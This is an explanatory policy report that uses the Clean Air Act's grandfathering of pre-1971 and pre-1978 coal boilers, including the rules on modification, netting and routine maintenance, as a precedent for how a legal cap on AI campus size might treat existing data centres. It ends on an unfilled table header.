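# Clean Air Act grandfathering as a precedent for exempting existing AI campuses from a size cap

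## Grandfathering, power plants and AI campuses

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule. If a law or treaty capped the size of AI computing facilities, its drafters would have to decide whether to grandfather the campuses already above the cap or make them shrink or close. Legislators have made this choice before, for power stations. The most thoroughly studied exemption is in the US Clean Air Act, which set strict federal limits for new plants and largely spared old ones. Even there, the evidence is surprisingly thin after half a century. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) notes that the permit programme at the centre of the dispute has largely gone without a comprehensive retrospective review.

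The term "grandfathering" comes from American voting law after the Civil War. States set high barriers to voting but exempted anyone whose grandfather had been an eligible voter, which in effect meant white citizens. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, gives present-day examples ranging from the federal tax code to the local licensing of interior designers. Economists use the name vintage-differentiated regulation for all rules that treat old things more leniently than new ones, for example by setting a looser limit. Grandfathering is the extreme case, in which the old thing faces no new requirement at all.

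### Coal plants and the Clean Air Act

A coal-fired power station burns coal in a boiler, a furnace lined with tubes of water. The water turns to steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. Many stations have several boilers of different ages, and emission limits generally apply to each boiler separately, so one site can have both exempt and regulated boilers.

Coal is usually 0.5 to 5 percent sulfur, which becomes sulfur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas contributes to acid rain, and medical research links even short exposure to asthma and bronchitis. In 1990 coal-fired generation produced about 70 percent of US sulfur dioxide emissions, some 16 million tons.

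A plant owner can cut that figure in two main ways. One is to buy coal with less sulfur, which tends to be expensive because the deposits are in inconvenient places. The other is to install a scrubber (formally, a flue-gas desulfurization unit), which passes the exhaust through a reagent, commonly a limestone slurry, that binds the sulfur before the gas reaches the chimney. A scrubber removes between 50 and 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide, depending on its type and how the owner runs it.

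Bialek and colleagues cite 2003 federal estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. A boiler with a scrubber also burns about 2 percent more fuel for the same electricity, and the chemicals are corrosive enough to shorten its life. An owner who can legally do without a scrubber therefore has a lasting cost advantage over anyone building a new plant.

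How long that advantage lasts depends on how long the old plant stays in operation. Before the Act, the usual estimate of a coal plant's economically useful life was about 30 years. By 2012, according to The Regulatory Review essay, more than three-quarters of US coal capacity had been in service for more than 30 years, and close to a fifth for more than 50. Bialek and colleagues report that over 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Those ages do not prove that the exemption kept the plants open, since the original estimate may have been too low.

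Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air quality standards, which limit the concentration of pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them in its counties. State plans cover old plants, but usually with milder limits than the federal ones for new plants. Those federal limits, the New Source Performance Standards (NSPS), apply to new and modified plants under section 111 of the Act. The first standard for coal covered boilers with more than 73 megawatts of heat input whose construction began after 1971, and it allowed 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. After Congress amended the Act in 1977, a stricter version also required large utility boilers to remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise emit, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. The same amendments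 introduced New Source Review (NSR), which requires owners to get a permit before building a plant or substantially changing one. (Bialek and colleagues also treat the scrubber requirement as part of NSR, but legally it is a performance standard.) Permits for new coal boilers took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014, and in counties that don't meet the air quality standards, the applicant must generally also secure offsetting cuts in emissions. A plant whose construction began before the cut-off date, called an existing source, is exempt from both NSPS and NSR until its owner modifies it.

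### AI campuses

An AI campus is a group of data centre buildings, on one site or several connected sites, that an operator runs as a single AI computing facility. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these campuses through satellite images and permits, defines them slightly more loosely, as buildings that share an owner or operator, house hardware specialised for AI, and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). Under Epoch's definition the buildings need not be networked together, which could matter a good deal for a size cap.

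The relevant hardware is the accelerator, a chip specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Training a large model means splitting one calculation across many thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The links between them, called the interconnect, help make a building full of chips work as one machine, and are also why operators pack the chips so tightly. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and the heat ends up in rows of outdoor chillers or cooling towers large enough to see from orbit.

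Electric power is the usual measure of a campus's size, partly because outsiders can estimate it from that cooling equipment. IT power is the capacity available to servers, networking and storage, while total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and everything else. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the Epoch AI entry for March 2026 lists 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of total power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

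The other measure is computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four campuses with the most IT power in late November 2026. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Campus and chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
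| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The fifth, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has 473 megawatts. All 96 sites that Epoch covers total 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

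These figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that an IT power figure falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. That is accurate enough for following the industry, but a regulator enforcing a legal limit would want meter readings.

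Much larger campuses are coming. The same ranking projects 2,263 megawatts of IT power for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028, 1,925 for an enlarged New Carlisle, 1,750 for OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and 1,632 for Meta's Hyperion. The projected increase in computing capacity is proportionally larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site by the end of 2028, more than four times the present record.

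Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The gap is consistent with each megawatt running roughly 40 percent more computing every year, which is close to the rate at which AI hardware has been gaining in energy efficiency, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), already describes a 100-megawatt data centre as large but "no longer frontier-training scale".

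Most of the largest AI data centers are American. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) placed only three Chinese sites among the top 60 in August. China is building large sites too. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it.

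An existing AI campus changes faster than an existing coal boiler did, partly because more of the investment is in equipment that the owner can replace while keeping the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has cost about $31 billion so far. In the March 2026 entry, when only two of its buildings were running, chips and other computing equipment made up $5.4 billion of a $7.8 billion total, or more than two-thirds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in the United States takes about 24 months from project approval to first operation, and they model data centres over a 12-year life cycle. Planners once assumed 30 years for a coal plant.

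### Facility caps

A facility cap is a legal limit on the power, chips or computing capacity of one AI campus. An exempt campus exceeds the cap but may keep operating because it existed when the cap took effect.

The cap's unit determines which campuses are exempt. Of the four campuses in the table, only New Carlisle would exceed a cap of 1,000 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 and Abilene would exceed a cap of one million H100-equivalents, but New Carlisle would not, because its Amazon chips do less computing per megawatt. A power cap would also allow more computing as hardware improves. If efficiency kept rising 40 percent a year, a campus held at constant power could do more than five times as much computing after five years.

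A facility cap also differs from a pollution limit because it restricts size directly. The Clean Air Act never stopped a utility from building a plant as big as the old ones, provided the new plant was clean. Under a facility cap, nobody could build another campus the size of an exempt one at any price. The exemption would save the owners of existing campuses money and also protect a capability that no newcomer could lawfully match.

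The case for limiting size rests on the fact that the computation used to train a model equals the cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, while a campus with the capacity of Colossus 2 would need about a quarter of an hour. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, but the ratio between the two times stays the same.

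*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty based on this logic. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and, outside monitored facilities, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025). Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same jobs. An owner therefore could not avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings and networking them.

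The draft treaty resembles a facility cap but isn't one. Its 16-chip line determines which clusters inspectors must monitor, and the main restriction inside a monitored facility is on what the chips do. The draft also grandfathers existing chips, since it doesn't require their destruction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could therefore restart quickly with the chips it had, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties decommissioned the chips and the factories that supply them. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the safe uses of existing AI models, and they concede that the political will for even that version does not yet exist.

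American legislators have introduced many bills on data centres, but have not focused on capping their size. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new bills in statehouses and Congress in the 12 months to August. The most far-reaching federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt new construction rather than limit size. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. In November, campaigners proposed a "Limits to AI Act" in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). As far as public reporting shows, no cap on the size of an AI campus was in force anywhere in early December 2026.

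So far, few campuses are large enough to exceed such a cap. Four of the sites Epoch tracks would exceed a cap of 500 megawatts of IT power if it took effect now. At least seven would exceed it at the end of 2028 if the owners keep to their present plans.

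## Which power plants were exempted in 1970 and 1977, and why

The Clean Air Act has two cut-off dates for large coal boilers, one for the 1971 performance standard and one for the stricter standard that followed the 1977 amendments. A boiler on which construction began in 1975 therefore counts as new under the first standard but is exempt from the second.

### The cut-off dates

The 1971 performance standard applies to boilers that can take in more than 73 megawatts of heat and whose construction began after 17 August 1971, according to Nebraska DWEE's *Fossil-Fuel-Fired Steam Generators*, a state regulator's guide to the rule. A coal plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so the threshold is about 25 megawatts of electrical output, which is small for a power station. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still lists the original coal limit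 of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat.

If coal yields 12,000 Btu per pound and is 3 percent sulfur, a million Btu requires 83 pounds of it, containing 2.5 pounds of sulfur. Sulfur doubles in weight when it burns to sulfur dioxide, so the boiler emits about 5 pounds of the gas. To cut that to 1.2 pounds, the owner could install a scrubber that removed about three-quarters of the gas, or buy coal with about 0.7 percent sulfur instead.

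After 1978, buying cleaner coal was no longer enough for new utility boilers. The eCFR's *Applicability and designation of affected facility* applies the stricter standard to utility boilers above the same size whose construction began after 18 September 1978. EPA's *Electric Utility Steam Generating Units* defines a utility boiler as one built to sell more than a third of its potential output, and more than 25 megawatts, to the grid. The eCFR's *Standards for sulfur dioxide (SO2)* keeps the 1.2-pound ceiling and also requires the owner to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that the coal would otherwise give off, or 70 percent if the remaining emissions are below 0.6 pounds. Coal with 0.7 percent sulfur meets the ceiling untreated, but the boiler's owner must still remove 70 percent of the sulfur dioxide, which in practice takes a scrubber.

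The table below shows the rules for a large utility boiler that its owner has never modified. It leaves out the newer limits for boilers whose construction began after February 2005.

| Construction began | Federal performance standard for sulfur dioxide | Usual way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 August 1971 | None | Nothing to do |
| 18 August 1971 to 18 September 1978 | 1.2 pounds per million Btu | Low-sulfur coal or a scrubber |
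| After 18 September 1978 | 1.2 pounds, plus removal of 70 to 90 percent | Scrubber |

Potts (2007), in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, added that most of what the pre-1971 plants emitted was not then subject to federal regulation at all.

New Source Review (NSR) is separate from these limits. To get an NSR permit, the owner must show that the plant will not cause a breach of air quality standards. In areas with clean air, the owner must also show that the plant will use the best available control technology, which the permitting authority judges case by case. A boiler whose construction began in 1985 needed the permit and also had to meet the performance standard.

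Bialek and colleagues use "NSR" for the whole set of rules, as does *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, which traces NSR to the 1970 Act and describes it as a requirement to install pollution controls. The label matters when comparing estimates, because a boiler from 1975 counts as exempt in a study of the 1977 rules but as regulated in a study of the 1971 standard.

A plant counts as existing if its owner had "commenced construction" by the cut-off. Under EPA's general regulations, an owner commences construction by starting a continuous programme of building or by signing a contract to carry one out within a reasonable time. A utility could therefore secure the older rules for a boiler it had contracted for but not begun to build.

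Owners who waited for the final rule before signing were not exempt, however, because the Act sets the cut-off at the day EPA proposes a standard. CustomsMobile's copy of *Standards of Performance for Fossil-Fuel-Fired Steam Generators* gives 23 December 1971 as the publication date, four months after the cut-off. The stricter standard became final only in 1979.

That left companies about seven and a half months between the statute and the proposal in 1971, and thirteen in 1977–78. A coal plant needs a site, financing, a fuel supply and a boiler designed for that fuel, so a company starting from nothing would have struggled to reach a binding contract in that time. Companies with well-advanced projects were much better placed. Because lead times were long, exempt plants also kept opening for years. Bialek and colleagues describe boilers dating from as late as 1982 as largely exempt.

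### What Congress expected

Neither law put an end date on the exemption, mainly because legislators thought the plants would close on their own. A lobbyist who worked on the 1970 bill recalled in Grist's *The Clean Air Act story back to the beginning* (2009) that environmental groups urged Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the drafting, to make all plants, old and new, clean up. Businesses replied that old power plants, refineries and factories would soon retire and weren't worth the expense, and Muskie compromised. This is an advocate's memory of events almost forty years earlier, but other evidence supports it.

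Bialek and colleagues report that Howard Baker of Tennessee told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". Muskie's aide Leon Billings remembered Baker in *The Muskie Legacy* (2005) as a ranking member of the subcommittee that wrote the Act. Bialek and colleagues call it a hearing on New Source Review, but they use that term so broadly that he may have been speaking before the 1970 Act or before the 1977 amendments. Even if he spoke in 1977, his forecast meant that most of those plants would close by 1997. According to Grist, 145 coal plants built before 1950 were still operating in 2009.

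A 20-year-old plant that closed on Baker's schedule would have been between 25 and 40 years old when it closed. That range includes both the usual planning figure of 30 years and the 40 years that Rabinowitsh, writing about litigation against Duke Energy, says Congress had in mind. Many plants outlasted both figures, so the choice between them makes little difference. A legislature that exempted large AI campuses because it expected their chips to be obsolete soon would be relying on the same sort of forecast.

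As a back-up, Muskie relied on the national air quality standards, which every state had to meet. He expected them to force old plants to clean up wherever they were causing harm. Billings later told Revesz that Congress had not seen itself as giving old plants a pass, as Lienke recounted in *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), the transcript of a panel discussion. The Senate committee supports his account in its 1970 report, where it wrote that existing sources "should meet the standard of the law or be closed down". Craig Oren, a law professor at Rutgers, quotes the report in *Struggling for Context* (2016).

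### Why lawmakers spared old plants

The most common argument for exempting existing plants was cost. Engineers can design a new plant around a scrubber, but adding one to a plant not designed for it can require expensive rebuilding. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, give the cost of such retrofits as the typical reason for exempting existing polluters. Hsu (2006) reports the same reasoning behind the 1977 exemption, along with a worry that suddenly changing the rules would upset owners' expectations and discourage investment.

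On Revesz and colleagues' panel, William Bumpers, a lawyer whose clients include coal plants, estimated that scrubbers for one 600-megawatt plant cost about $500 million. He argued that requiring controls on every major source in 1970 would have cost billions or even trillions of dollars, and that much of the money would have been wasted because many uncontrolled plants are in places where the air already meets the standards. His argument holds only if the damage occurs near the plant, but much of the damage from sulfur dioxide occurs elsewhere.

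Politics also favored exempting existing plants. Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Senate committee above Muskie's subcommittee, and Harley Staggers, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill, were both from West Virginia. Oren finds it hard to imagine Randolph accepting controls that endangered his state's coal mines. Muskie was competing with President Nixon for credit on the environment, hoped to win the presidency in 1972, and needed Republican votes. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, says the bill was drafted behind closed doors, mostly by politicians who were not environmentalists.

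Exempting existing plants also divides the opposition. The Regulatory Review essay explains that a company that has finished expanding may welcome strict rules for new plants because they keep competitors out. Only firms that still plan to build have much reason to oppose the rules.

Oren offers another explanation, which concerns new plants. Muskie wanted to regulate pollution by the harm it did, regardless of what available technology could achieve, so the 1970 Act relied on air quality standards. But if those were the only limits, a company could save money by building where the air was still clean. Cities with dirty air, and their unions, would then resist strict rules for fear of losing industry to the South. A uniform national standard for new plants removed that incentive. Existing plants were already built, so the reasoning did not extend to them. On Oren's account, Congress was adding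 a rule for new plants rather than excusing old ones from a general rule.

Section 111(d) of the law does apply to existing sources, but only for pollutants that fall outside both the air quality standards and the rules on hazardous substances. Oren's example is the foul-smelling sulfur gases from pulp mills. If EPA limits such a pollutant at new mills, the states must regulate it at old mills too, though they may consider how long a mill has left to run. Sulfur dioxide has an air quality standard, so section 111(d) doesn't cover it. Revesz and Lienke noted in Power Magazine's *Learning from the Clean Air Act's Tragic Flaw* that in 2016 EPA still could not set national performance standards for old plants' sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides.

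### State limits and tall stacks

Existing plants were exempt from the federal performance standards but still came under the state plans, which had to show how areas with dirty air would meet the health-based standards within three years. Revesz and Lienke's statement, in the same article, that existing plants could go on polluting in unlimited amounts is therefore true only of the federal performance standards. States usually limited either the sulfur dioxide per million Btu or the sulfur in the coal. Bialek and colleagues found that the limits varied with a boiler's age, size, location and number of chimneys, and that some states set them boiler by boiler. A few limits were severe. According to Oren, Indiana at first held plants near the Kentucky border to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, the same limit as for a new plant.

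Enforcement was poor. Lienke told Revesz and colleagues' panel that states often lacked the money or the will to act when a plant ignored its limit. In the few cases where a state sued, the court gave the plant a later deadline. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress tried to move oil-fired plants to coal, and many states abandoned their more ambitious targets.

Plant owners also met the standards without cutting emissions by building taller chimneys. The standards limit the concentration of a pollutant at ground level. A taller chimney releases the gas higher up, where the wind spreads it before it comes down, so readings near the plant improve even though the plant emits just as many tons. The sulfur dioxide drifts downwind, forms fine particles and acid rain, and may land in another state, whose regulators have no authority over the chimney.

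In 1977 Congress restricted the use of tall stacks to meet the standards, and years of litigation followed. The restriction was meant to close a loophole for old plants, but it created another exemption because owners never had to take down stacks they had already built. The same amendments prohibited plants from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet the standards, but EPA did not use this provision until 1996. Until then, a downwind state that petitioned the agency had to prove that a particular distant plant was responsible, and states could rarely do so with the computer models of the time.

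Exempt plants faced some other federal rules, including limits on hazardous pollutants, though EPA was slow to apply those limits to power plants. An owner who modified a plant in a way that raised its emissions could lose the exemption.

### The "tragic flaw" thesis

Revesz and Lienke make the fullest case against the exemption in their book *Struggling for Air* (2016). They argue that a utility replaces a plant when the savings from running a more efficient one exceed the cost of building it. If only new plants need scrubbers, building costs more and the savings shrink, so the utility keeps the old plant longer. The exemption becomes worth a lot of money, and owners spend heavily on lobbying and litigation to preserve and widen it. In The Regulatory Review, Revesz and Lienke conclude that exempting an industry only delays its opposition.

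On this view, the Obama administration's rules on cross-state pollution, mercury and carbon dioxide, which opponents called a "war on coal", were late fixes to the 1970 law that earlier administrations of both parties had begun. Revesz and Lienke use "tragic flaw" in Aristotle's sense, an error made in ignorance. They do not think Congress should have held old and new plants to the same standard from the start. They point to the Clean Water Act of 1972, which gave existing factories five years to meet a lenient standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. They suggest Congress could also have ended each power plant's exemption when the plant turned 30 years old.

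William Rosenberg, who ran EPA's air office under President George H. W. Bush, disagreed during Revesz and colleagues' panel. He said that, carbon dioxide aside, the Act had worked very well with grandfathering because Congress and EPA could add rules as they became necessary. Total emissions partly support him. Power Magazine reports that emissions of six common pollutants fell by more than two-thirds between 1970 and 2013. Lienke answered that people had died because of the delay. The cross-state rule that finally covered many old plants came some 45 years after the Act and was projected to prevent about 13,000 premature deaths a year.

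### Oren's critique

Despite the tone of his article, Oren calls the claim that grandfathering led utilities to extend the lives of their plants "almost certainly right". He disputes that Muskie should have foreseen this or could have prevented it.

In 1970, coal seemed to be in decline. It had been losing its other markets since the Second World War, and utilities such as Consolidated Edison in New York were switching to oil, mostly because it was cheaper. Others were planning nuclear plants, and as late as 1979, EPA expected nuclear capacity to more than double between 1985 and 1995. Scientists were still arguing in the 1980s about whether Midwestern sulfur dioxide damaged the Northeast. Industry dismissed scrubbers as unworkable, and Congress did not effectively require them until 1977, when a coalition of environmentalists and high-sulfur coal producers pushed the mandate through. The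 coal producers feared that new plants would otherwise buy low-sulfur coal elsewhere.

Oren also rejects the comparison with the Clean Water Act. Existing factories already needed federal permits to discharge into rivers, so the 1972 law built on a programme that was running, and Congress had already seen standards based on water quality fail. He also doubts that a mandate for old power plants would have achieved much. The 1972 law required EPA to set standards for power plants' cooling-water intakes, which kill fish and other organisms, and the agency did not issue them for existing plants until 2004.

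This is a convincing defence of Muskie in 1970. Revesz himself told the panel that until recently academic writing on the subject had largely done what the politicians did, working out the best standard for new plants and only then asking how much relief to give old ones, so a senator could hardly have been expected to do better. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Revesz and Lienke's own label already describes the error as innocent.

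The defence is much weaker for 1977. By then the oil embargo had revived demand for coal and given states a reason to relax their limits, contrary to both of Muskie's assumptions. Congress also knew about tall stacks, because it legislated against them that year. A nuclear boom was still expected, which partly excuses Congress. But it made new plants much more expensive by requiring scrubbers while leaving old plants exempt, and Oren himself identifies the scrubber requirement as the main reason for utilities to put off retirement. The requirement came from the House as a concession to coal interests, so Congress was responsible for it even though Muskie was not.

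Oren's doubts about enforcement are harder to settle. The cooling-water case shows that a statutory duty can go unfulfilled for decades. But according to The Regulatory Review, the same statute's discharge standards for existing factories eliminated the vast majority of pollution from those sources. A national limit for old power plants might have had either result.

His political objection is strong against immediate controls on old plants but weaker against an exemption with an expiry date. If the plants were going to retire at about 30 years old, as industry had told Muskie, ending the exemption at that age would have cost their owners very little unless the forecast was wrong. Randolph and Staggers might have blocked even that, but they would have had to argue that the plants would still be running past that age.

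## Modification: the change that ends an exemption

Congress set no expiration date for the exemption, but an owner can lose it by modifying the plant. Section 111(a)(4) of the Clean Air Act, as published by GovInfo, defines a modification as "any physical change" to a stationary source, or a change in how it operates, that increases the amount of any pollutant it emits or makes it emit a new one. Congress wrote this definition in 1970 for the performance standards (NSPS). In 1977 it applied New Source Review (NSR) in clean-air areas only to newly built plants, but it soon extended the review to modified plants through a technical amendment that referred to the 1970 definition.

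A modification requires both a change and an increase in emissions. If a utility runs its boiler for more hours to meet rising demand for electricity, emissions go up, but EPA's regulations do not treat longer hours alone as a change. If the utility rebuilds a turbine and burns no more coal than before, it has changed the plant without increasing emissions. The boiler stays exempt in both cases.

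Courts have read "change" broadly. In 1985 Kentucky proposed to relax its fluoride limit for an aluminium plant, whose owner could then switch off its wet scrubbers and emit another 1,174 tons of gaseous fluoride a year. According to the 1988 opinion on Justia, the state wanted a guarantee that this would not count as a modification, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that it did. Judge Boggs dissented, arguing that the rule was meant to get pollution controls installed during building work, when they can be most effective, and that switching off a scrubber creates no such opportunity.

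Even installing pollution controls can be a modification. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears challenges to national EPA rules, held in 2005 that such projects are physical changes. If a new device cuts one pollutant but significantly increases another, the owner needs a permit. Under NSPS, a change of ownership is not a modification (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), so a plant's buyer also acquires its exemption. If a facility cap worked the same way, an exempt AI campus would be worth more to a developer than a new site subject to the cap.

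### Boiler or plant?

The Act defines a stationary source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits air pollution. That could mean one boiler or a whole power plant. Suppose a plant's owner overhauls one boiler, which then emits 3,000 more tons a year, and closes another that was emitting 4,000. The owner has modified the source if the source is the boiler, but not if it is the whole plant, because the plant's emissions have fallen by 1,000 tons a year.

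EPA applies NSPS to each boiler separately but NSR to the whole plant. Under NSR, an owner may subtract emission cuts in one part of the plant from increases in another, which is called netting. The D.C. Circuit established this principle in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), as it recalled in July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw). The owner needs a permit only if emissions from the whole plant increase, and the offsetting cuts must come from the same plant at roughly the same time.

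The matter took longer to settle for areas with dirty air. In 1980 EPA ruled out the plantwide definition there, and in 1981, under a new administration, it reversed itself. Its new rule let states treat all the polluting equipment on adjoining properties as one source, as if under a single bubble, provided the equipment belonged to the same industrial grouping and was under common control. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and the D.C. Circuit agreed with it, reasoning that a bubble suits a programme meant to maintain air quality but not one meant to improve it.

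The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–0 in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). It found that Congress had no specific intention about the bubble, and held that where a statute is silent or ambiguous, judges should accept an agency's reading if it is reasonable. This rule became known as Chevron deference, one of the most cited doctrines in American administrative law. The Court abandoned it in 2024 but left the results of the older cases standing.

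The case for the bubble is that owners can cut pollution wherever it costs least, and that they will modernise more readily if doing so lets them avoid a permit. But the D.C. Circuit's worry was also reasonable. An owner who was going to close a worn-out boiler anyway can use the closure to offset an increase at another old boiler, so the plant's total emissions stay level when they would otherwise have fallen.

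EPA made netting a two-step calculation in 1980. In Step One, the owner determines whether the project itself will cause a significant increase, which for nitrogen oxides or sulfur dioxide means 40 tons a year. If it will, in Step Two the owner adds other recent increases across the plant and subtracts recent decreases. A decrease counts only if regulators can enforce it in practice and it happens no earlier than five years before construction starts and no later than the new increase. The project needs a permit if the total is still significant.

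The bubble's definition of a source is close to the usual definition of an AI campus. If a facility cap worked the same way, the owner of an exempt campus could shut one data hall and open another as long as the site's total did not rise.

### Which repairs are routine?

Since 1971, EPA has excluded "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" from the definition of modification, first for NSPS and later for NSR, so that the repairs every boiler needs, such as replacing a leaking pipe, don't require a scrubber. EPA did not define "routine". It weighs the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work, and any other relevant factors, to reach a common-sense conclusion.

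The leading case on this approach is the Seventh Circuit's *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990). It concerned the company's Port Washington plant, north of Milwaukee, which had five 80-megawatt coal-fired units that entered service between 1935 and 1950. By 1983 the plant was in poor condition. The air heaters, which warm the air before combustion, had deteriorated badly on four units. Four units also had serious cracks in their rear steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from water. The company had lowered the pressure in two units to reduce the risk of a drum bursting, and had shut down unit 5.

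Wisconsin Electric had planned to retire two of the units in 1992 and the other three in 1999. Instead, it proposed spending at least $70.5 million on what it called a life extension project, to keep the plant running at full capacity until 2010. Each new steam drum would be 60 feet long, with walls more than five inches thick, and each unit would be out of service for nine months.

The company argued that replacing old parts with similar new ones did not change the plant but only let it run as before. The court rejected this because Congress had written "any physical change", and because the company's reading would "open vistas of indefinite immunity". Under that reading, an owner could replace one major component after another without the plant ever counting as new.

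The court also agreed with EPA that the work was not routine. Neither EPA nor the company could find a comparable renovation at any other power plant, and the company had never replaced a steam drum of that size at any of its coal-fired units. The company listed forty air heaters that other plants had replaced without triggering the rules, but most or all of them differed in design from Port Washington's plate heaters, which had to be removed whole. The judges accepted EPA's view that they were not comparable.

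Wisconsin Electric's best argument was that all repairs extend a plant's life, so life extension cannot distinguish major work from routine work. The judges answered that a plant's expected life already allows for ordinary repairs, but this project would carry the units well past the retirement dates the company had set. This test works when the owner has committed to a retirement date in writing. The court noted, though, that even Wisconsin Electric's dates appeared to be non-binding estimates, and an owner who expected such a dispute could avoid announcing a date.

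The company also cited EPA's reconstruction rule. Under NSPS, an owner "reconstructs" an existing unit by installing new components that cost more than 50 percent of what a comparable new unit would cost. The unit then has to meet the standards for new ones even if its emissions do not rise. The company argued that the expense of its work should not count against it because the air heaters would cost less than 6 percent of a new facility. The court disagreed because the reconstruction rule has a different purpose, to discourage owners from rebuilding a worn-out plant instead of replacing it. A project that costs far less than 50 percent of a new unit can still be a modification if it raises emissions. NSR has no reconstruction rule because EPA decided in 1980 that it was unnecessary there.

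In October 2003, under President George W. Bush, EPA tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a fixed percentage. *EPA v. New York*, the Department of Justice's later petition to the Supreme Court, lists three conditions under which a replacement would automatically count as routine. The new part had to be identical to the old one or serve the same purpose. Its cost, including associated work, could not exceed 20 percent of the cost of replacing the whole process unit, which at a power station means roughly one generating unit. And the replacement could not alter the unit's basic design or cause it to exceed a legal emission limit.

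This would have exempted a great deal of work. Port Washington's air heaters, at under 6 percent, would have been well below the percentage limit. The percentage applied to each replacement separately, so an owner could have renewed most of a unit in stages. The third condition offered little protection because many old plants were emitting less than their permits allowed, so an owner could replace a part and then increase emissions to the permitted level.

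New York and other states sued, along with environmental groups, and the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule in December 2003, before it took effect. Three judges of that court struck it down in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) because the statute covers "any physical change". EPA argued that it could choose among the several meanings of "physical change". The judges agreed that the phrase has several meanings, but held that Congress had included them all by writing "any". Everyone in the case accepted that replacing equipment is a physical change in ordinary speech, so a replacement that increased emissions by more than a trivial amount was a modification, however little it cost. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the government replied that someone who says "I'll see any film" may not mean films showing in another city. The Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

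The ruling made the older exclusion for routine maintenance harder to justify, since a routine repair is also a physical change. The court explained that an agency may always overlook trifles, and that EPA itself had for over two decades described the exclusion as limited to trivial cases. The Department of Justice warned that the court's logic, taken to its extreme, would threaten even this narrow exclusion. The exclusion has survived, and EPA still applies it case by case.

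| Rule | Cost test | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
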